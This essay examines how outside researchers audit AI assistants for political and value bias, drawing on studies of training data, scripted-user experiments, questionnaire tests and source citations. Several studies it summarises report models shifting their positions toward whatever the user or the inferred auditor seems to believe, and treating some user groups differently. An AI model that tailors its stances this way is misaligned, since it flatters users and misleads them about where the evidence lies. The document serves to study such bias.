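# Auditing AI assistants for political and value bias: what outside researchers need from developers, and why developers withhold it

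## How an AI assistant comes to have a political slant, and who wants it checked

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions and writes text in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its competitors include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The developer, the company that trains the model and runs the product, adds instructions, filters, a search tool and often a memory of earlier conversations. Here, "model" means the trained program alone and "assistant" means the whole product, because test results for one do not always hold for the other.

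Hundreds of millions of people ask AI assistants questions, including political ones, and the answers can change their minds. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI system cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent and shifted preferences between candidates. American conservatives complain that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude lean left, while Grok's critics say its owner, Elon Musk, has pushed it to the right.

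Political bias is a systematic difference in how an assistant treats political positions, parties or the people who hold them. A single lopsided answer may be chance. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge bias by whether an assistant treats matched requests alike. They don't count a strong opinion alone as bias. For example, someone who hates cats is not biased against them if they dislike all animals equally. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to criticise Christianity, it gave a long list of harms, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Other researchers measure the political positions an assistant expresses, and the two approaches can give different results for the same assistant.

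Value bias is broader than political bias. It is a systematic preference for some moral or cultural values over others that reasonable people hold, whether or not any political party promotes those values. An outside audit is a test of an assistant by people who do not work for its developer.

### From training text to final answer

Take one question, "So should abortion be legal?", and follow it through the layers that shape the reply.

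The earliest influence on a model's political slant is the text it learned from. In pre-training, a developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts the next word of web pages, books and articles well. If those texts argue for legal abortion more often than against it, the imbalance could carry over. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training collections of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents leaned either way, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the documents and the stance of the resulting models correlated at 0.88 on average,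 where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ceron and colleagues describe this only as an association. They covered few issues and did not retrain a model on different text to see whether its answers changed. They could do the study only because the models' developers had published the training data.

After pre-training, a model mostly just continues text. Timoneda explains that if it is asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training teaches it to answer questions. The developer first trains the model on questions paired with good replies, then has human raters rank several replies to the same prompt, and trains the model toward the kind they preferred. For a question about abortion, somebody has to decide whether a good reply takes a side, sets out both sides or declines to answer. Written guidelines settle part of that, and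 the raters use their own judgment for the rest. Brookings' *The politics of AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that the raters' bias was the kind that worried him most.

It is unclear how much of a model's slant comes from post-training and how much was already there. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. Before post-training, nearly all the models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction you would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, but most of the Chinese models shifted far less. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the earlier versions may have leanings that a forced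 choice does not reveal.

Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that the direction of a model's policy views was mostly set before post-training. Both findings may be right, since welfare policy and disputes between states are different subjects. The post-training data they could examine was more lopsided than the pre-training text, with roughly 4.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in one set and 6.3 in another.

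Developers can change the next layers, the system prompt and filters, much faster. The system prompt is text the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters in 2025 put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts xAI had used. By July of that year, more than half the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Filters can block a question before it reaches the model or alter the reply before it reaches the user.

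An assistant that searches the web before answering can also pick up a slant from the sources it chooses. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google search models. Nine percent were to news outlets, and those outlets leaned clearly liberal, though few had a poor record for accuracy. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found a tilt in the other direction in an Icelandic service, whose web search favoured outlets with right-leaning audiences and never cited the public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. Both studies score outlets by their audiences rather than by the content of the cited articles.

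The reply may also depend on who is asking. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened fresh ChatGPT accounts and gave them either Republican-sounding or Democratic-sounding views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They stored the views in ChatGPT's memory or settings, then asked eight questions on other topics in new conversations. Answers given to the "Republican" accounts said more about the economy and local matters, while those given to the "Democratic" accounts said more about democracy and global ones. The study was small, and the comparison rests largely on the two researchers' reading of the answers. *PersistBench* (2026) calls the general failure memory-induced sycophancy, meaning that stored beliefs change an answer that ought to be the same for everybody.

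Users see only an assistant's replies, not the layers that shape them. Timoneda tested assistants with scripted users who revealed their views on abortion in small talk, then asked the question and followed up twice to press for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 percent of its answers and moved toward the user's side. Google's Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and hardly ever for anyone else. Grok 4.3 mostly declined, but when it answered, it went along with conservatives and gave liberals answers near the middle. Some months earlier, Timoneda had run the same scripts on an older Grok, which accommodated both sides. Timoneda could show that Grok had changed, but not which layer had changed or whether xAI intended it.

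### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In August 2023 the University of East Anglia announced that ChatGPT had a significant left-wing bias, based on *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023). The researchers had ChatGPT respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, with no assigned role, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, they repeated this 100 times with the statements in shuffled order and averaged the answers. Statistical tests showed that the answers given without a role resembled the Democrat's. Versions of the test for Brazil and Britain found a similar lean toward Lula and Labour.

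Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected within days. Their reply, AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, first pointed out that the study had not tested ChatGPT. The study had sent its questions through the API, the interface by which software reaches a model directly, to an older model called text-davinci-003. The two were easy to confuse because OpenAI had described ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003, and the university's press release referred to "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". But they were different models, and OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT to decline controversial political questions. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT itself, it declined to give an opinion on 52 of them with GPT-4 and on 33 with GPT-3.5.

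The prompt was also a problem. It required the model to choose one of four options, without explanation, for a whole batch of statements at once, which is not how people normally talk to an assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor found that merely forcing a multiple choice raised ChatGPT's rate of direct answers to about 80 percent. They also credited another critic, Colin Fraser, with a more damaging finding. The prompt always asked for the average Democrat's answer before the average Republican's, and when Fraser swapped the two, the model's "own" opinions agreed with Republicans most of the time. Repeating the prompt a hundred times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a flaw in the prompt itself.

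So the paper was weak evidence, though Narayanan and Kapoor said ChatGPT might still express liberal views to users. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, had tested the real product that April, also with a forced choice. It found consistent left-leaning answers on abortion, immigration and taxes, but no coherent view on other subjects. For example, ChatGPT rejected both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2025) later reported a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and the average American's, a claim of value bias as much as of political bias. This time Motoki and colleagues specified that they had tested the paid version based on GPT-4.

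Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the bias that matters most is whatever shows up in ordinary use, and that outsiders cannot study it without knowing what people ask. They therefore wanted developers to publish regular reports on how people use their assistants.

### Who wants disclosure

*AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, gives a full statement of the conservative case. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, starts from an embarrassing incident in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator drew the Founding Fathers as black women and Nazi soldiers as racially diverse. It argues that people noticed because the pictures contradicted basic historical facts. A slanted answer about policy contradicts nothing so obvious, so it is harder to notice. This is a good argument for disclosure even if no one acted in bad faith.

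The institute does suspect bad faith, but its evidence for that is thinner. It cites an online exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should bias its model toward "better policies" and Altman thanked Graham for the "feature request" and promised to do it. It is at least as plausible that they were joking, and the institute offers no evidence that OpenAI acted on the suggestion. The evidence about Grok is stronger. KRWG (2025) recounts that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised a fix by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

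The institute wants a law requiring the largest developers to publish their training objectives, intended values, policies for different kinds of content, post-training changes, and the methods and results of their bias tests. It does not want the government to choose the values. With this information, customers could switch products and courts could hold companies to what they had published. Other conservatives share the complaint. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a right-leaning watchdog, told Fox News in 2026 that apart from Grok the industry "remains a black box". Google replied that it designs Gemini to favour no ideology.

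Academic researchers and policy groups make similar requests for different reasons. Timoneda wants documentation of whom a system answers, how its replies vary with the user and the topic, and what changes between releases. Ceron and colleagues want the make-up of training data documented, and Brookings wants to know how companies choose their raters. Few of them expect to find that anyone slanted a system on purpose. Ceron and colleagues found a leftward skew in ordinary web text, and they do not think forcing the data into balance would solve the problem. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute expects disclosure to reveal progressive values that somebody wrote in deliberately, while Musk's critics expect the same documents to reveal his influence.

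Auditors want four kinds of access. First, they want to be free to test an assistant as ordinary users encounter it, with its instructions, search and memory in place. Second, they want the rules it operates under, including the published statement of how the model should behave, the system prompt and the filters. Third, they want records of use, in a form that protects privacy, so that their tests resemble what people really ask. Fourth, they want to see the company's training data, its instructions to raters and its own bias tests, because without these they are mostly guessing which layer produced an answer.

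## Stating a bias claim so that it can be tested

In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure is hard to use because it doesn't show how many answers were biased, in whose favour, or compared with what.

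An auditor has to settle those points before asking a developer for any access. The claim "ChatGPT is biased" is too vague to test. "ChatGPT recommends Democrats more often than Republicans to voters who say they dislike both parties" can be tested, because it names a behaviour, a group of users and a comparison that could come out the other way. The wording also determines what the auditor will need. Anyone can count the websites an assistant cites, but finding out whether it answers conservatives and liberals differently takes hundreds of controlled conversations.

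### What an average hides

Suppose an auditor scores three assistants' answers on abortion from 0 (it should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should be legal in all cases). Half of the test users are liberal and half are conservative. Assistant A refuses to give anyone a view, and the auditor records each refusal as a 5, reasoning that taking no side is a middle position. Assistant B tells everyone that abortion should be legal with meaningful limits, which scores a 5. Assistant C gives liberals an answer that scores an 8 and conservatives one that scores a 2.

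| Assistant | Liberal users get | Conservative users get | Average | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a refusal, recorded as 5 | a refusal, recorded as 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

An auditor who publishes only the average will call all three centrist. But only C treats users differently, and none of its users receives a centrist answer. C's average also depends on the mix of users in the test. If 60 of every 100 test users were liberal, the average would be 5.6, with no change in the assistant.

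C's answers sit three points from the middle on each user's own side, so it doesn't favour a party in any simple sense. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It would therefore be true to claim that C "gives different users different answers", but not that it is "biased toward the left".

Timoneda makes the same argument about averages and proposes recording separately whether a model takes a position, what the position is, and whether either depends on the user. This gives five types of behaviour. An "engager", like C, answers most users and shifts toward each user's view. A "fixed position" model, like B, gives most users the same answer. An "abstainer", like A, declines to answer everyone. A "selective abstainer" answers some groups of users and declines to answer others. A "conditional engager" usually declines but sides with the user when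 it does answer. This type is probably the easiest to miss, because its many refusals pull its average toward the middle.

The scheme depends on telling a refusal from a moderate opinion, which is hard. Timoneda's test is whether the model presents the view as its own, so "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position, while "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" counts as a refusal. Both answers might leave a user with much the same impression.

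### Six models and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first three are closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and Timoneda used them through the developers' APIs. The other three are open and ran locally, so none of the conversations took place in the apps that ordinary people use.

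The design comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Here, scripted users differ only in a randomly assigned political identity. The strongly conservative user tells the model that life starts at conception and that abortion should be illegal without exceptions. The strongly liberal user complains about the rights women have lost since the Supreme Court's Dobbs ruling. Both then ask whether abortion should be legal, and a comparison group asks the same question without revealing a political identity.

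Abortion and Catalan independence were the contested topics. Climate change and the evil of Nazism were topics with a settled answer, and pineapple on pizza was a topic with nothing at stake. Most topics had five identities, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Each combination of model, topic and identity had 50 conversations, for a total of 7,500.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. They first sorted each answer into position or refusal, agreeing 93.9 percent of the time, and then placed the positions on a 0 to 10 scale. Timoneda had publicly registered the scripts, the scoring rules and the main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it difficult to choose a measure afterwards for its striking result.

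These are the results for abortion:

| Model | Share of answers refused | Average position, from the lowest user group to the highest | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | too few answers to compare | selective abstainer |
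| Gemma 4 | 100% | no answers | abstainer |

The problem of averages appears in DeepSeek's results. With refusals left out, its answers moved 1.53 points toward the user for each step along the identity scale. When Timoneda counted refusals as 5s, the movement shrank to 0.36. Grok's movement fell from 0.73 to 0.15, while the result for GPT-5.5, which rarely refuses, hardly changed.

Whether GPT-5.5 favours liberals depends on the measure. On a scale from 0 (a complete ban on abortion) to 10 (legal without restrictions), its answers averaged 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.40 with strongly liberal users, who want no restrictions, and 4.82 with strongly conservative users, who want a complete ban. Judged by how far it shifted, the model looks even-handed or slightly generous to conservatives, since it moved about 2 points toward them and 1.6 toward liberals. This comparison is rough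 because the 6.79 comes from first answers only. Judged by how close it ended up to each group's own view, the model favoured liberals, finishing 1.6 points from their position and 4.8 from the conservatives'. An auditor who hasn't said beforehand which measure counts as bias can report whichever result they prefer.

The interesting difference with Claude is in who gets an answer, and it is plain when strongly conservative users are compared with everyone else. Claude took a position in only 48 answers to strongly conservative users, which is too few to tell which way its views move. No single user could notice the difference in access, because a liberal who gets a polite refusal can't know that a conservative got a reply.

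A model may also adapt its replies to a user's politics before it refuses a question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the models' earlier replies, written while the users were still describing their views. The last of these replies from DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek then declined most of the direct questions.

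That analysis also shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The first version of the instructions counted any pushback against the user as a lean toward the other side, and in a small pilot the two judges' scores were slightly negatively correlated. The final version scores the position a reply ends up taking. Under that rule, Claude's last replies to strongly conservative users average 2.97, which counts as accommodation. But these users wanted no exceptions, and every one of those replies argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, so the replies could equally be called disagreement.

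A model's type depended on the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone, while DeepSeek answered most people, and its answers matched their views across almost the whole scale, from 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. Grok answered 56 percent of the questions from strong unionists and 5 percent of those from strong separatists, and its answers leaned unionist regardless of the user's views. On pizza, all six models sided with the user. Since they can accommodate users, their restraint on abortion must come from something in how the developers built them.

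On the settled topics, most models' answers changed little with the user's views. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On the climate change scale, 10 represents the scientific consensus. Four models' scores for strong sceptics and strong believers were within two tenths of a point of each other. Gemma stayed close to the consensus but took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

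Grok was also the only model to carry a user's politics over to a subject the user hadn't raised. After the abortion questions, the script asked whether people should have free access to guns. Of the answers in which Grok took a position, 35 percent of those to strongly anti-abortion users were a bare "Yes", compared with none of those to users who supported abortion rights. The apparent strength of the effect depends on which model judged the answers. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0, the most permissive position on guns, but Claude scored it as 5, and the pattern is not statistically significant on Claude's scores alone.

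The older Grok in Timoneda's comparison was Grok 3, tested on abortion in February 2026, five months before Grok 4.3:

| User | Grok 3: share answered | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share answered | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
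| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

The newer Grok stopped siding with strong liberals and became much more willing to answer conservatives. But with refusals counted as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an auditor tracking only that number would have seen little change. The comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the February conversations were not part of the registered plan, a single judge scored both sets, and some cells are tiny (Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice). Nobody can collect more Grok 3 conversations now, because xAI no longer offers the model.

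The weakest part of the main study is the check on the judges. Timoneda scored 700 answers from an earlier pilot, but the judges treated only 145 of these as taking a position. On those, the judges came within a point of Timoneda's score 78 percent of the time. However, the pilot used an older GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion, so the check didn't test the judges on the conservative half of the scale, where the Grok findings fall. I still trust the large contrasts, such as DeepSeek's eight-point spread, far more than any difference of half a point.

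### The auditor as part of the test

In most bias tests, the auditor sends the model a questionnaire and scores its answers, with no user involved. Motoki and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Political Compass. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that even in these tests models adapt to the kind of person they infer would send a questionnaire to a language model.

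In April 2026, researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions, so they could calculate which party's answers each model's answers were closer to. When the questions had no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments.

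They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most, adding a single sentence at the top and changing nothing else. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

| Who is asking | Share of the 500 questions on which the model came closer to Democrats, across six models |
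|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A one-sentence introduction from a conservative user put all six models on the Republican side for most questions. On the Political Compass, every model except GPT-4o crossed from left to right. Measured by distance from the two parties' answers, the models shifted about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. An introduction from a university researcher auditing AI made almost no difference.

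Törnberg and Schimmel think that is because the models already treat the asker as someone of that sort. When they had the models describe who was probably asking, 94 percent of the responses named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. They also had the models pick the answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, which is not far below the 87 percent for a declared progressive and well above the 19 percent for the conservative.

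The eightfold ratio probably exaggerates how unequally the models accommodate the two sides, because a model that already agrees with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. The phrase "as a conservative Republican" may also work partly as an instruction to write like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this likely explains part of the effect, but doubt that it explains all of it.

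One of their side tests makes me doubt the strongest version of their conclusion. They tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, as a student doing homework and as a retiree with a survey that had come in the mail. The student introduction didn't change the answers. The other two moved them to the right by about 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the left lean came mostly from the assistant assuming that the asker was a liberal academic, the retiree introduction should have removed much more of it. It seems that most people who don't say they are conservative would get roughly the answers that auditors get.

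The older questionnaire results still hold, but they mean less than people have assumed. The left lean is real under the usual conditions, and it shows up in newer models too. If anything, the Political Compass understates it. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing moves the score to the right and only 20 where it moves the score to the left, so a model that tended to agree would land on the right. But a questionnaire score cannot predict the answers a conservative will get. Instead of "this model leans left", an auditor should write "this model leans left when the person asking reveals nothing about themselves", and publish the scores for other askers next to it.

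Forced choices also matter here. Törnberg and Schimmel's models had to answer by picking a letter, whereas in Timoneda's open conversations, most models declined to take a side when a conservative asked about abortion.

### Parties recommended and sources cited

In *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, Zilinsky (2026) objects to questionnaires altogether because a chatbot has no opinions and no vote. Zilinsky argues that researchers should instead test how it handles the tasks people give it, including helping them decide whom to vote for. Zilinsky gave twelve models short descriptions of a voter and asked whether that voter should choose a Democrat or a Republican, randomizing the order of the parties.

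Voters who called themselves liberal or conservative across the board got the advice you would expect, but the advice tilted Democratic for voters with no obvious party. For people with mixed views, such as economic conservatives who are socially liberal, the models recommended voting Democratic 42 percent of the time and Republican 34 percent. For people who said that they agreed with neither party or felt politically homeless, the figures were 27.9 percent and 15.1 percent. Eight models had a statistically significant lean with this last group. Six leaned Democratic, while xAI's and DeepSeek's models tended to recommend Republicans.

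"The model prefers one party even when a voter rejects both equally" is, I think, one of the cleaner ways to state a bias claim. Such a voter has given the model no reason to prefer either party, so a preference has to come from the model. The weakness is that the voters in this test state their politics in one tidy sentence, which real people seldom do.

An assistant can also influence voters through the sources it relies on. On September 25, 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico. They had asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like independent local newspapers. The analysts argued that voters were receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation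 to US Voters?*, 2026).

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of 168 answers cited at least one of the partisan news sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2 percent each), Claude (50 percent), Gemini (41.7 percent), Meta AI (37.5 percent) and Grok (29.2 percent).

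The audit collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, so each percentage is based on only about 24 answers, and the middle of that ranking means little. The prompts also involved the sites in question, so the audit can't show how often an ordinary election question leads to one. NewsGuard has a commercial interest too, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The missing labels are still a solid finding, because one disclosure in 168 answers doesn't depend on fine distinctions and anybody can repeat the count.

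The problem also looks avoidable. A month later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin targeting key House races. ChatGPT's responses drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

NewsGuard's audit also found left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. This gap looks more like political bias, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many articles, a chatbot that cited whatever it came across would produce about the same ratio without any political preference. Whether the ratio shows bias depends on what the auditor thinks it should have been.

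### Compared with what?

One possible standard is what people would find without the assistant. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the sources in AI answers with ordinary search results and found that both led to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates. This comparison can show whether chatbots do worse than search, but not whether the search results were any good.

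In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) treated choosing a standard as part of their study. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, and again before that year's US presidential election, they used automated browsers to send four search engines neutral queries such as "who should I vote for". They put similar questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Then they counted the parties, politicians and issues mentioned in about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

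Testing a claim that an assistant mentions a party too often or too rarely requires a baseline for how often the party should come up. Equal shares would give a tiny party as much attention as a governing party, and shares based on the last election would favor whoever won it. Polls are more current. Press coverage is closer to the material that search engines and models have to work with, but it includes any slant the press has. Damião and colleagues calculated the results against each of these four baselines.

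In Europe, Google over-mentioned the radical right on every baseline, by 32 percentage points compared with past results, 30 compared with polls and 17 compared with press coverage. Whether ChatGPT did so depended on the baseline. It named the radical right more often than polls or past results would justify, but not more often than the press did. In the United States, Google mostly mentioned issues that matter more to Republicans, while ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

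These results measure something different from the questionnaires on which models lean left, so the two need not conflict. Damião and colleagues counted mentions without recording whether they were favorable. A model that constantly criticized the radical right could therefore score as over-representing it. The chatbot half of the study is also small and covers models from 2024, so the evidence about search engines is much stronger.

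Researchers often use public opinion as the standard for stances as well. Timoneda drew on surveys to set 4 to 6 as the neutral range for abortion, and Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the average American. But researchers then have to choose which public to use, and there is no obvious choice for an assistant with users all over the world.

The problem is worse for value bias, where the usual accusation is that an assistant applies one culture's morals in another. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, answer format and order of options across 300 set-ups. On average, most models scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. The language of the test clearly affected the scores, but Debevc and colleagues conclude that the reasoning behind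 them did not become culturally distinct. So an auditor who finds a model more permissive in one language than in another hasn't yet shown that the model reflects the values of each language's speakers.

They also warn against reading too much into a score near the centre of the Political Compass. The questionnaire dates from 2001, and there is no reason to suppose its zero point matches the average opinion of any country today. A model that picks its answers at random will also score near the centre, so a score near zero may come from a moderate model or from one that isn't responding to the content of the questions.

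Expert consensus works as a standard where it exists, as on climate change. The climate example also shows that "equal treatment" can mean treating users equally or treating positions equally. A model that tells both sceptics and believers that humans are warming the planet does the first but not the second, and an auditor who required the second would penalise it for a correct answer. On abortion, experts can supply facts about medicine and law, but they have no consensus on what the law should be.

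Difficulties like these lead some people to say that no neutral standard exists. Timoneda writes that neutrality is itself a position on how to handle political speech, and Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that anyone can write a truly neutral prompt. The scoring of answers on Catalan independence is an example. An answer that the matter should be settled within the Spanish constitution scores a 3 or a 4, on the unionist side, because the constitution is what is in dispute. A unionist could reply that pointing to the law is as neutral as an answer can be. The few answers that Claude gave to users who had revealed nothing were mostly of this kind, so whether Claude leans unionist depends on whether such answers count as neutral.

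I think the objection is correct about some bias claims and irrelevant to others. Assistant C gives liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2, and the gap is six whether the neutral point is 3 or 7. Nobody needs to know the right answer on abortion to see that Claude replies to one group far more than to the rest, or the right party to see that Zilinsky's homeless voters hear about one party more than the other. Claims of this sort require agreement only that two users, or two requests, are alike in the ways that matter. People can dispute that too, for example by arguing that criticising Christianity and criticising Islam, the pair that Phan and colleagues used, are not really the same request. But that dispute is about two sentences that everyone can read, so it is much narrower than a dispute about where the political centre lies.

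Other claims need a standard of comparison, but the auditor can at least choose it before seeing the results and try more than one. Damião and colleagues found that Google over-represented the radical right before the European election by every standard they tried. ChatGPT did so only when compared with polls and past results, so a claim about ChatGPT has to name those standards.

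## Testing the product people use, not only the API

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It told them to give one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

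OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the API and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly raised the same objection to the East Anglia study in 2023, and OpenAI may also be right. The objection also applies to Timoneda and most other researchers who test closed models, because they use APIs too. If API answers are a poor guide to the product, outsiders know much more about the politics of the models than about the politics of the assistants people use.

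Evidence from the following week seems to support OpenAI. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only 2 recommended a candidate outright. But the Princeton questions did not forbid hedging. The two studies differ in wording as well as in how they accessed the model, so comparing them can't show how much the API affected the results.

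### Why most audits use the API

With an API, a small team can ask many questions. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes how MIT researchers ran more than 12,000 prompts on 12 models almost daily during the 2024 American campaign and collected over 16 million responses. Chat interfaces allow far fewer queries. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, kept to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, collecting 16 million responses would take 36 years.

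Other teams had to enter prompts by hand. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, but bot protection blocked their software, so they pasted in every prompt themselves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants copy messages between ChatGPT and a simulated user for 20 turns per conversation.

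The API also lets researchers choose a model version, set how random the answers are, write or omit the system prompt, and ask each question without any memory of the last. This control suits some purposes, such as studying what post-training did to a model, where the product's extra layers would get in the way. It becomes a problem when researchers draw conclusions about ChatGPT, which includes those layers.

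Wang and colleagues list the layers that a question passes through on its way to an answer. These are the ones that can differ between the app and the API:

| Layer | In the app | Through the API | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The account, the subscription and the developer's experiments may decide what answers | The researcher names a model | Whether changing accounts changes the answers |
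| User context | Custom instructions and earlier conversations | Only what the researcher sends | The effect of switching off the visible features |
| Developer's instructions | A hidden system prompt | None, unless the researcher writes one | The effect of copies that circulate online |
| Settings | The developer's choice of randomness and reasoning effort | The researcher's choice, within limits | The effect of changing them in the API |
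| Serving | Scheduling, caching, possibly separate computers | Similar, perhaps under other policies | Nothing |
| Model weights | Whichever version the app selects | The closest version in the documentation | Nothing |
| Tools | Web search and others may start by themselves | None, unless the researcher asks | The effect of switching most of them off |
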